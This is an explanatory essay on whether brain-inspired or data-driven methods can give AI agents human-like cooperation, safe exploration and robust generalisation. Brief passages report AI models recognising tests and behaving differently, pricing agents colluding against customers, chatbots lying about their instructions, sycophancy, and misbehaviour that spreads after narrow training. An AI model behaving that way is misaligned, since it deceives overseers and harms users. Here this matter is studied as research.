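# Can human cooperation and robust generalisation be reproduced in artificial agents?

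## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

AI safety is research on making artificial systems helpful to people and not harmful. Some researchers take people as the model of a safe system. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make this case in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of what neuroscience could contribute to the field. They argue that people are the only known general intelligence, and that people perform well in conditions far from their past experience, explore the world safely, and cooperate. If researchers could find out what in the brain produces these traits, engineers might be able to build it into a machine.

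Mineault and colleagues concede an obvious difficulty with the proposal, which is that people also wage war and favour their own kind. It also leaves much undefined. For example, a machine that shares its winnings in a laboratory game may not cooperate in the sense that matters on a motorway. Each of the three traits must be defined as something an experimenter can measure before anyone can say whether machines could have it, and the measures depend on some basic machine learning.

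### How a machine learns

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and each layer transforms them until the last one produces an answer. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's answer and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough rounds, the network can recognise faces even though no programmer wrote a rule for doing so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into objects.

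Developers train large models in several stages. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so the text itself supplies the right answer and nobody has to label the examples. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge that isn't tailored to a particular task. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning.

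Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each moment the agent finds itself in some state *s* and picks an action *a*; its rule for picking is its policy, π. A reward function *r(s, a)* says how good the outcome is. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the agent's objective as the largest possible value of

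J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

which is the reward the agent can expect, added up over time. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. Many methods also give the agent a value function, its own running estimate of how much reward lies ahead, so that it can register a blunder long before the game ends. For a chatbot the reward often comes from human ratings. For mathematics or computer code it can come from an automatic check of the answer.

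Dupoux and colleagues call this kind of learning notoriously sample-inefficient. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It depends heavily on inductive bias, which is what the learner favours before seeing any data. For example, a learner that already expects objects to stay where they are has less to learn about a kitchen.

Much of the recent evidence on cooperation comes from LLM agents. These are large language models that choose actions in an environment, usually with extra software that gives them tools and a memory.

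### Robust generalisation

To generalise is to apply knowledge or skill learned from particular cases to new ones. The easy case is in-distribution generalisation, which *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines as generalisation where the processes that produce the training and test examples are indistinguishable. All other generalisation is out-of-distribution. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use, and robust generalisation means performing well despite that shift.

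*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary cleaning robot to explain the problem. The robot learns to clean in an office. Its owner then sends it to a factory floor, where habits that were harmless in the office may be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues worry most that the robot will make a bad decision without recognising that anything has changed, and so carry on without warning anyone.

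Generalisation is simple to measure in principle. Researchers test the system in familiar conditions and again in shifted ones, then report the drop in performance and the size of the shift. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists statistical distances for measuring the shift, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The main mathematical theories of generalisation assume that training and test data come from the same source, and they offer no general guarantee when the sources differ.

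It is also hard in practice to tell whether a test is new to a system, because the tester must know what the system trained on, and developers of large models seldom disclose that. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on tests published afterwards, because material from the older tests had leaked into its training data. That was an early model, but leaked test material could also explain a high score from any system with undisclosed training data.

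A high score under distribution shift can also mislead. It shows that the system has kept a skill in the new conditions, but the system may be using that skill to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

### Safe exploration

A learner has to try new actions, and safe exploration means doing so without causing serious harm. Amodei and colleagues, for example, want a robot to experiment with ways of mopping but never to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

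The formal version adds a constraint to the reward. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a function *h* of the state *x* and requires *h(x) ≤ 0* at every step, indefinitely. In much work on safe reinforcement learning, only the finished policy has to satisfy the constraint. In safe exploration, every policy used during training must satisfy it too, which is much harder because a partly trained agent cannot yet predict what its actions will do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a simple example in which an agent on an island must reach a goal without touching the water. The agent receives its distance to the nearest water at each step and must keep that distance above zero even while it learns. Classical methods explore by taking random actions, which can move the agent into the water when it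 is next to it.

So the natural measure is the number of violations during training, but a robot that never moves would score perfectly on it. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early mistakes can trap an agent in overcautious behaviour and keep it from risky places where the rewards are high. They therefore report task performance alongside violations, and any claim that people or animals explore "safely" needs both figures.

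### Cooperation

Cooperation means acting for a joint benefit, at some sacrifice or risk to oneself. Whether a joint benefit is possible depends on the situation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges situations along a line, from those where the parties want exactly the same thing and need only coordinate to those, such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and no joint benefit is possible. Between these ends is a broad range of situations with mixed motives. Of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

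The hard cases in the middle are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. A standard example is the public goods game. Four players each have 10 tokens and decide, without knowing what the others will do, whether to put them in a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and shares it equally among all four players, including those who didn't contribute.

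| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

A token in the pool becomes two tokens, which the four players split equally, so the contributor gets back half a token and the other three share one and a half. A player therefore earns more by keeping the token, whatever the others do. But if everybody keeps their tokens, each player ends with 10 tokens instead of the 20 they would have had if everybody had contributed everything. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is larger than one and smaller than the number of players. If the experimenter multiplied the pool by five, even a selfish player would contribute.

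In this game, the measure of cooperation is the share of tokens that go into the pool. Richer settings need a more general measure. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains across many environments and with many kinds of partner. They place agents with unfamiliar partners in situations where an agent does well only if it finds and takes such gains. Doing well with a partner never met in training is called zero-shot coordination.

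Cooperation depends on disposition as well as ability. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. A player may understand that everyone gets 20 if all contribute, and still free-ride. Another may contribute every token because it has not understood the rules. The foundation does not want unconditional cooperation, because an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit and few people would deploy one. The desirable disposition is a tendency towards mutual benefit that withstands other players' attempts to exploit it.

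Dispositions are hard to measure. In the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli gives several reasons why cooperative play in a simple game is weak evidence of how an agent will behave outside it. The famous games probably appear in the training data. Small changes of wording can alter what a language model does even when the payoffs stay the same. A model may recognise that it is in a test and change its behaviour. An agent may also look cooperative only because it lacks the skill to pursue its own interests by defecting. Tilli expects strategic ability to improve, which would make lack of skill less of a concern and test recognition more of one.

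It also matters who the partner is. Machines can exchange far more information with one another than with people, sometimes in signals that people cannot easily interpret. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves by inching forward at a junction. Cooperation among machines may also be unwelcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word collusion for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, typically at somebody else's expense. For example, two pricing programs could cooperate to keep prices high, which would harm their customers.

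### What makes a comparison fair

All these measures can be used to compare machines with people or animals, but such comparisons easily go wrong. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour observed on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with one student who cheats and passes, and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Machines, too, can pass a test without the underlying capacity or fail despite having it.

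Differences in instructions often distort comparisons between people and models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that human subjects usually get an explanation and some practice rounds, while the model often gets only the question. The required answer format can also distort the results. For example, a false-belief test measures whether the subject understands that someone else can be mistaken. A model fresh from pretraining may assign the highest probability to the correct answer on this test but fail to reply in the required format.

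Prior experience is harder to equalise. Someone who masters a new video game in ten minutes has spent decades watching things fall and doors open. Ilievski and colleagues attribute much of people's ability to learn from a few examples to strong common-sense expectations, which come from evolution, experience or both. A machine learning the same game may have had trillions of training examples, or it may have started from nothing. Whether the person or the machine learns faster depends largely on how much of this earlier experience is counted, and there is no neutral point from which to start counting.

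Differences between bodies can also look like differences in learning ability. Dupoux and colleagues describe an old idea in developmental science that babies begin with a simplified world and only a few movements to control, because they are short-sighted and their muscles work in groups. A robot, by contrast, may have 200 to 300 independent ways to move. If the idea is right, some of what looks like superior learning in the child is due to the child's body. Bodies can also hide ability, since an animal may fail a test only because the test requires hands, or eyes that see fine detail.

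*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) gathers the usual advice, which is to test humans and machines under the same conditions, remove demands unrelated to the trait being tested, and borrow methods from the study of animal minds. Another error is to measure the nonhuman against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for this, anthropofabulation. For example, a machine that free-rides in one game out of five looks bad next to an ideal citizen, but it should be compared with real people playing by the same rules.

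### Four views

Researchers who want to copy the brain hold that the safe parts of human behaviour rest on particular neural mechanisms, which scientists can identify and engineers can rebuild. Others think that machines can learn to cooperate without copying the brain, from the vast record of human behaviour and from practice with other agents. A third camp, which includes Dupoux and colleagues, argues that current systems do not learn as animals do, through their own observation and action and throughout their lives, and that reliable behaviour in the real world depends on learning this way. Sceptics think that people are a poor model of a safe agent, and that a faithful copy would have human faults as well as human virtues.

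## The case for copying the brain's own mechanisms

Researchers who want to copy the brain point to how dependable its good traits are. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, says that people care very reliably about their standing with others. Even people with serious emotional problems tend to care about it. He believes evolution built this concern in. If he is right, some mechanism in how brains grow and learn produces it, and scientists can look for that mechanism.

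Mineault and colleagues make a similar argument about human cooperation in general. They write that evolution shaped the brain to constrain behaviour strongly, so that people could learn from a society and take part in it. Machines built with the same constraints would also have a kind of intelligence that people have long practice in dealing with.

Some of the mechanisms may be fairly simple. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolution hard-coded the way emotions adjust the human value function. He also thinks emotions work in a wide range of situations, including a modern world very different from the one they evolved in, because they are not very sophisticated. That simplicity would help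 anyone trying to copy them. But this is a guess based on one patient he recalls reading about, and he notes that hunger, another old drive, does not guide people well where food is plentiful.

### Eight proposals

Mineault and colleagues want to copy particular mechanisms of the brain, because a wholesale copy would bring human aggression and bias along with the virtues. They assess eight ways of doing this, each of which addresses one or more of three safety problems from a framework DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs. Specification means getting a system to do what its designers meant, not merely what they wrote down. Assurance means being able to check that the system is working as intended. Some proposals aim at all three problems by simulating a mind.

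The proposals also differ in how closely they imitate the brain. Mineault and colleagues compare them using three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr. For a fielder running to catch a ball, the computational level describes the problem his brain is solving, which is to get to where the ball comes down. The algorithmic level describes how his brain solves it, perhaps by adjusting his speed to keep the ball at a steady angle in his view. The implementation level describes which neurons are involved and how they connect.

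| Proposal | Marr's level | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model the sensory systems and reverse-engineer them | Algorithmic | Robustness |
| Simulate brain and body together, trained on recordings and behaviour | Algorithmic and implementation | All three, through simulation |
| Simulate the brain in biophysical detail | Implementation | All three, through simulation |
| Build better models of human cognition | Computational | Simulation and assurance |
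| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Algorithmic | Specification and robustness |
| Train AI on a curriculum that follows evolution | Computational | Specification |
| Infer what the brain rewards | Computational | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to look inside AI systems | – | Assurance |

Choosing only one level at which to copy the brain is risky. A simulation of every neuron would leave little out, but it is probably many years off and would waste a great deal of computing power. A description of the brain's goals is far easier to transfer, but it may omit whatever detail makes the brain robust. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend work at all three levels, which is prudent because the field is at an early stage and nobody yet knows which features of the brain matter for safety.

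The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic argument for simulating a brain, the most literal option. He argued that people could understand a simulated person because they already know how to reason about other people, and that the simulation would start with human motives. It would also require enormous investment in scanning equipment, which would give the rest of the world advance warning. Mineault and colleagues see weaknesses in each of these arguments. For example, people may not understand a mind that runs much faster than theirs, and human motives include the wish for power. But they argue that a simulation only has to be safer than the other routes to general intelligence. At a workshop they cite, participants rated brain emulation as potentially the most useful contribution of neuroscience to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

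### A network that predicts neurons

Vision is the area where researchers have most fully tested whether engineers can transfer a trait from brains to machines. An attacker can change a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that no person would notice, and an image-recognition network will confidently label it a microwave. One explanation is that images contain many features that predict the right label in familiar conditions but fail after a small change. A network that only needs to score well in training will use them. On this account, evolution has selected brains that rely on more reliable features.

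To find out how brains generalise, researchers build sensory digital twins, which are neural networks that predict how an animal's neurons respond to what it sees. In a typical project, they show thousands of pictures to several mice and record thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing. They then train a network to predict each neuron's firing from the picture. A shared core turns the picture into features, and a separate readout for each neuron combines those features into a prediction. Once the twin is accurate, researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible in a live animal.

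Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies and found that accuracy followed the same sort of curve in all the brain areas they examined:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

Here *t* is the total recording time, and FEVE, the fraction of explainable variance explained, is the share of the non-noise variation in a neuron's response that the twin predicts. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *a* and *c* are constants fitted to each area. Because time enters as a logarithm, each doubling of the recording time changes the input to σ by the same amount. The curve flattens near the top, so going from 80% to 95% takes a larger multiple of the recording time than going from 50% to 80%.

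The projected time to reach 80% is about 3 hours for V1 in macaque monkeys, 8 hours for V1 in mice and 26 hours for macaque V4, a later visual area. A session with current electrodes lasts three or four hours at most, so one session should be enough for macaque V1, but V4 would need implanted electrodes or recordings combined over several days.

These figures are more encouraging than they should be. They apply to the readout for a single neuron, whereas anyone who wants to know how the brain sees needs the core. Mineault and colleagues show with simulations that a poor core puts a ceiling on everything else:

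FEVE = R² · σ(a log t + b log R² + c)

R² is the best score the core allows. If it is 0.6, the twin will never predict more than 60% of the response, however long the recording. Cores also improve slowly with more data. In one set of mouse data, the constant *a* was 1.13 for the readouts and 0.15 for the core. By that estimate, an improvement that takes twice the data in a readout takes roughly 180 times the data in the core.

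Researchers can pool data across animals to train a core. One group trained a core on eight mice and about 66,000 neurons, after which 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse worked as well as 76 minutes from that mouse alone. For this reason, Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that sessions of two or three hours will be enough for good models of individual neurons in mice and macaques. The curve has another problem, which is that the test pictures in most of the studies resembled the training pictures. A score of 80% is therefore weak evidence of how well the twin would handle unfamiliar pictures, which is the ability researchers want to copy.

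The direct way to test whether a network that imitates neurons would inherit their robustness is to train one purely to imitate neurons, at scale, and then attack it with misleading images. As far as Mineault and colleagues knew in 2024, nobody had done this. Several groups had used neural data as an extra constraint on image-recognition networks, with good results. One group pushed a network's internal activity towards that of 8,000 mouse neurons, and its accuracy on noisy images rose by 22.5%. But most of these groups compared their networks with ordinary ones. A harder comparison would be with networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on the misleading images used in attacks.

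Mineault and colleagues simulated learning from brain data, using a robust artificial network as the "teacher" in place of a brain. They trained "student" networks to classify simple digit-like patterns, then tested them under attack. With the smallest amount of training data, a student that learned only from the teacher's answers scored 45%. A student that also matched the teacher's internal activity scored 62%, and one given adversarial training scored 68%. Combining matching with adversarial training added at most another percentage point. On a harder set of images, increasing the noise in the teacher's activity reduced and eventually eliminated the benefit of matching. Real neurons are noisy, though a good digital twin might filter out some of the noise. Mineault and colleagues describe the direct path from brain data to robust machines as rather narrow. They are more hopeful about understanding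 how the brain forms robust representations and using that to design new algorithms.

### What the brain rewards

The other route is to copy the brain's goals. A reward function does not depend on the hardware that runs it, so engineers could in principle move it from a brain to a machine without copying any neurons. They could also edit it, leaving out the drives that lead to aggression or the pursuit of power. Even ordinary human drives might make a machine safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, because each additional paperclip is worth as much as the last. But a thirsty person stops wanting water after a few glasses. An agent whose rewards faded in this way would have much less reason to pursue a goal without limit.

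Neuroscientists have a good lead on where to find the brain's reward signals. Certain neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire more when an outcome is better than expected, and less when it is worse. This matches a quantity in reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value the agent assigned to the state it was in, V(s′) is the value of the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. Rearranging the equation gives r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′). So if experimenters could measure δ from dopamine neurons and estimate the two values, they could calculate what the brain had counted as a reward. Mineault and colleagues suggest trying this, but expect it to be messy because different dopamine neurons carry different signals, the signals depend on the animal's internal state, and the rewards change over a lifetime.

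Songbirds show that a brain can reward something much more abstract than food. A young bird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a passage comes out better than expected, and their activity dips when one comes out worse. Higher brain areas that have learned the tutor's song send this evaluation to much older reward circuits. Mineault and colleagues suspect that people come to value money or beauty in a similar way. The example shows how a learned standard can become rewarding, but not how the genome selects that standard from everything else the bird learns.

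Attempts to infer the brain's goals by other means have stalled. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In another method, researchers train artificial networks on various tasks and treat the network most like the brain as evidence of what the brain is optimising. On nine sets of visual data, the best matches barely improved in six years. In language, a network that predicts the next word and a network that translates German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people who spoke only English. Those people's brains were presumably not translating from German, so a good match cannot show which task the brain has learned.

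### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks scientists who study the adult brain's learned contents are studying the wrong thing. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and learns everything within a lifetime. He roughly estimates that it makes up 96% of the brain. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in advance, and it supplies the rewards that make eating when hungry good and pain bad.

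On this view, an adult's conscience is hopelessly complicated, but simpler circuits start its development. Byrnes wants scientists to work out the inborn drives beneath human social and moral intuitions. Engineers could then edit these drives and install them in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a person. His earlier post on the problem, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, was meant only to illustrate the kinds of algorithm to look for, while his later work attempts an answer. Ideally, Byrnes says, the answer would be readable pseudocode that fits human behaviour and makes evolutionary sense, with an account of how neurons run it.

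### How a genome could specify a wish for approval

The programme depends on working out how the genome makes people care about social standing, which Sutskever calls really mysterious. He can easily imagine how evolution made people want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical and the genome can contain instructions for connecting the smell sensors to the dopamine neurons. But there is no sensor for social standing. The brain has to infer who thinks well of whom from many clues, and it has to learn most of the relevant concepts first. Sutskever also thinks evolution produced this concern quickly, since the more sophisticated social desires appeared fairly recently.

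Sutskever suggests, but then rejects, the idea that the genome marks a location in the brain and treats activity there as good. This would rely on brain regions sitting in roughly the same place in everybody. Patel doubts the idea because other senses take over the visual areas in people born blind, and he would be surprised if blind people stopped wanting others to like them. Sutskever's stronger objection is that some children have had half of their brain removed, and all the usual regions then develop in the other half. He concludes that the theory is wrong because the locations can't be fixed.

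Byrnes had been working on the same puzzle since 2019. The cortex, as he describes it, is full of learned patterns without labels. One pattern might represent, for example, the fact that Jun just said Xiu finds you cute, and the Steering Subsystem has to respond to it without being able to interpret it. In his solution, the genome specifies only a crude detector, and a learning process later connects that detector to the concept.

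He explains the first steps with spiders. Circuits in the brainstem respond to anything that skitters and set off a feeling of alarm. They sometimes react to harmless spiders and miss dangerous ones that stay still. A predictor, a small learning system next to these circuits, receives signals from the cortex and learns which patterns accompany the alarm. After some experience, the idea of a spider is enough to trigger the alarm, which is why people jump when told there is a spider behind them. When the brainstem circuits fire, they also draw the person's attention to the spider, and the predictor learns only at such moments. Otherwise it might attach the alarm to whatever the person was daydreaming about.

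Byrnes argues that the same machinery works for people. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and human movement, and predictors extend the response to the mere thought of another person. In the last and most speculative step, the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body when the detectors fire. For that fraction of a second, any feeling the cortex represents is therefore not the person's own, and the Steering Subsystem can treat it as the feeling of whoever they are thinking about. This lets the brain identify another person's pleasure or pain without needing a concept of either.

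A single circuit could then produce several social motives. Suppose it rewards the brain when someone it classes as a friend feels pleasure. The result is compassion, or spite if the sign is reversed for enemies. Byrnes adds that the circuit responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about you. It therefore mostly rewards you when other people feel pleasure while thinking about you, which is close to a wish for their approval. The objection that refuted Sutskever's guess doesn't apply to this explanation, because the predictors can learn from the relevant patterns wherever the cortex puts them.

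Elsewhere in the interview, Sutskever suggests a partial alternative, in which empathy emerges because the brain models other people with the same circuits it uses to model itself, as this is the most efficient way to do it. The genome would then not have to specify empathy. But sensing what others feel doesn't make anyone want to please them, and a swindler can use the same ability. Byrnes also relies on the brain simulating other people's feelings, but he adds the reward that turns the simulation into a motive.

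In two 2025 posts, Byrnes named the resulting drives Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and used them to explain more of social life. Approval Reward could explain why people follow norms. If others admire honesty, for example, being honest earns their approval. The philosophical paper *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* reaches a compatible conclusion, arguing that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so have passed norms on.

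A reader of *Social drives 2*, the post on Approval Reward, raised a good objection. Punishing a rule-breaker wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of good values, so approval could keep the practice going but would not explain how it started. Byrnes answered with a two-stage story. First, people get angry at anyone who makes their life worse, as when one sister lobbies for sushi and the other wants pizza. Everybody learns from such quarrels that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what that person is doing. After that, a person can get angry at a liar partly to show an admired friend how much they value honesty. The story is plausible, but Byrnes admits he has not worked out how the brain switches from treating someone as a friend to treating them as an enemy, and his first stage needs that mechanism.

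He regards the two subsystems, the detectors, and the predictors as very secure, feels "pretty good" about the steps involving attention and empathy, and calls the particular social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. The general picture has some indirect support. Mineault and colleagues note that most of the genetic variety among brain cell types lies beneath the cortex, as one would expect if genes specified many small circuits there. This makes inborn drives of some kind more likely, but it is far from evidence for a compassion circuit.

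### Does it speed up the wrong thing?

A machine that generalised as well as a person would be more capable as well as safer, so copying the brain could speed up AI more than it protects people. Sutskever, for example, studies human generalisation because he thinks it is the main thing current models lack, and he hopes to use what he learns to build superintelligence. Mineault and colleagues accept that some approaches could increase the danger, so they favour those that improve safety without adding much capability.

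The reply is stronger for social drives than for perception or learning. A better visual system makes any robot more capable, including a dangerous one, whereas a drive to feel sympathy adds little to its skills. Research on these drives is also scarce. Mineault and colleagues found surprisingly few studies of how brains encode inborn rewards, but many on how brains learn from them. Byrnes adds that somebody may build a brain-like AGI whether or not safety researchers approve, and that people would then need to know how to make it care about them. That argument is weaker if future systems are still based on language models, which get much of their behaviour from human text.

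A wish for approval may not make a machine safe, either. A machine that wants to be liked may well flatter people, and Mineault and colleagues list sycophancy among the traits they would want to screen out. Byrnes, in a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment is hard" discourse seems alien*, denies that he is offering Approval Reward as a sure solution. In the same exchange he attributes sociopathy largely to weak approval and sympathy rewards, and the pursuit of dominance mainly to a different drive. If he is right, engineers would have to get the whole set of drives right, because a machine with the drive for dominance but not the other two would be worse than one with no social drives.

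### Will the data arrive in time?

Neuroscience moves slowly compared with AI. According to Mineault and colleagues, the number of neurons that scientists can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and about every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. Over a decade, electrode recordings would grow nearly 4-fold, imaging about 75-fold, and computing power more than 4,000-fold even at the slower rate. Digital twins also improve only with the logarithm of the data, so steady progress requires exponentially more recording.

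Mineault and colleagues consider a two-year doubling time feasible for electrodes, given enough funding and a coordinated effort. That would mean a 32-fold increase in ten years. They also propose projects for the next seven years, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. That timetable may still be too slow, and the work would still fall short of simulating a human brain.

Byrnes's programme seems less demanding because it wouldn't require recording the whole cortex if the circuits that matter are small and inborn. Scientists have already traced some of the connections behind separate rewards in fruit flies and in parts of the mouse brain that regulate social needs. Much less is known about such connections in people. Mineault and colleagues count social instincts, affection and parental care among the poorly understood rewards.

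Since 2024 the theory has advanced more visibly than the evidence. Byrnes released a third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* as a preprint in May 2026, after the two posts on social drives. But to his knowledge, nobody has yet found the neurons that would mark somebody as a friend or an enemy. He expects them to be among hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied yet, especially in humans. To investigate the earlier step, in which the brain registers another person, he suggests finding the inborn face detector, tracing where its connections lead, and studying the candidates one by one.

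## The case for learning cooperation from human data and from other agents

Byrnes wants scientists to search hundreds of small groups of neurons for the source of human social motives. Other researchers think engineers can skip that search, because cooperation consists largely of skills and customs that a machine could learn without a human brain. People have left a huge written record of how they ask favours, keep promises, quarrel and make up, and language models already train on it. Agents might learn whatever the record leaves out by dealing with one another.

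### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, is "very hesitant to take inspiration" from brains, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. His reason is that evolution produced brains, whereas developers train language models to imitate what people have put on the internet. He says this training produces a ghost or spirit, not an animal.

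In a later post, *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that formed animal minds and language models. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world and compete for mates, which gave them strong drives for power, status and dominance. They also lived among others of their kind, so much of the brain's effort goes into bonding, forming alliances and telling friend from foe. A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to guess what each task rewards, and commercial tests on large numbers of users push it towards flattery.

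For cooperation, a ghost has the advantage of lacking an inborn drive for dominance, which Byrnes's engineers would have to leave out. But it also lacks inborn sympathy, and the nearest thing to Approval Reward in its training is the upvote. It learns about kindness from text, which also contains a great deal about dominance. Karpathy only partly supports the case for doing without animals, since he thinks developers should make their models more animal-like over time.

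### How predicting text can teach a norm

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how a system trained to guess the next word could learn how to behave. All three authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one example, a Claude model that has only been pretrained completes a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write a plausible continuation, the model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. It also helps to know that a friend's reference ought to be warm, since a lukewarm one is significant only because it falls short of that.

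A model can learn about social roles in the same way. In many societies, a child addresses an unrelated adult by title and surname, while the adult uses the child's first name. A model predicts both forms of address better if it tracks who is talking to whom. Text also records what happens to people who break the rules. On a web forum, for example, an insult often draws a rebuke, so a model that expects the rebuke will make fewer prediction errors.

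After pretraining, the model can therefore imitate many characters, including swindlers. Developers need it to play one of them consistently. The simplest method is to present the user's request as part of a written dialogue with a helpful assistant and let the model predict the assistant's next line. In one early version, researchers put fourteen sample conversations before the request. Post-training goes further, but Marks and colleagues argue that it mostly selects and refines a character, which they call the Assistant, that the model could already imitate.

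Marks and colleagues argue that each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. It could reward the chatbot for claiming not to know them or for saying that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but the first is dishonest, and Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding it would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. The same reasoning could explain why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly in other situations.

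There is some direct evidence that training a model on descriptions of behaviour can change how it behaves. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another, researchers added extra descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text, and the finished assistant behaved better. Adding descriptions of badly behaved systems made it behave worse. The second result matters more here because cooperation often requires a sacrifice, which answering in German does not.

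### Four abilities

Reading about cooperation may still not prepare an agent for a partner whose interests conflict with its own. Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research programme, Cooperative AI, on what such an agent must be able to do. They describe alignment research as mainly concerning a machine and the person it works for, while their programme concerns two or more parties with separate interests. Two assistants that each served their owner perfectly could still end up in a social dilemma with each other.

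The first ability is understanding, which includes predicting what others will do and knowing what they want. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers choosing between two problems to work on. The first strongly prefers one problem, while the second likes both equally but wants to work on the same one as her colleague. If the second researcher doesn't know which problem her colleague prefers, she may choose the other one, and both end up worse off.

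Communication helps players cooperate when understanding isn't enough. In the Stag Hunt game, two hunters get 1 point each if both hunt a stag. Anyone who hunts hare gets 0, and anyone who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only for a player who is more than about 55% sure that the other will join in. A hunter can resolve this uncertainty by saying "stag", because if the other believes her and hunts the stag, her own best move is to hunt it too.

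Talking helps less when interests conflict, and then the parties need a way to commit. In Dafoe and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 1 point each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. But if one player can bind himself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does, the other gets 1 point for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so she cooperates. Drivers face a similar problem in heavy traffic, where one may be willing to let another cross her lane, but only if she can be sure he won't stay in it.

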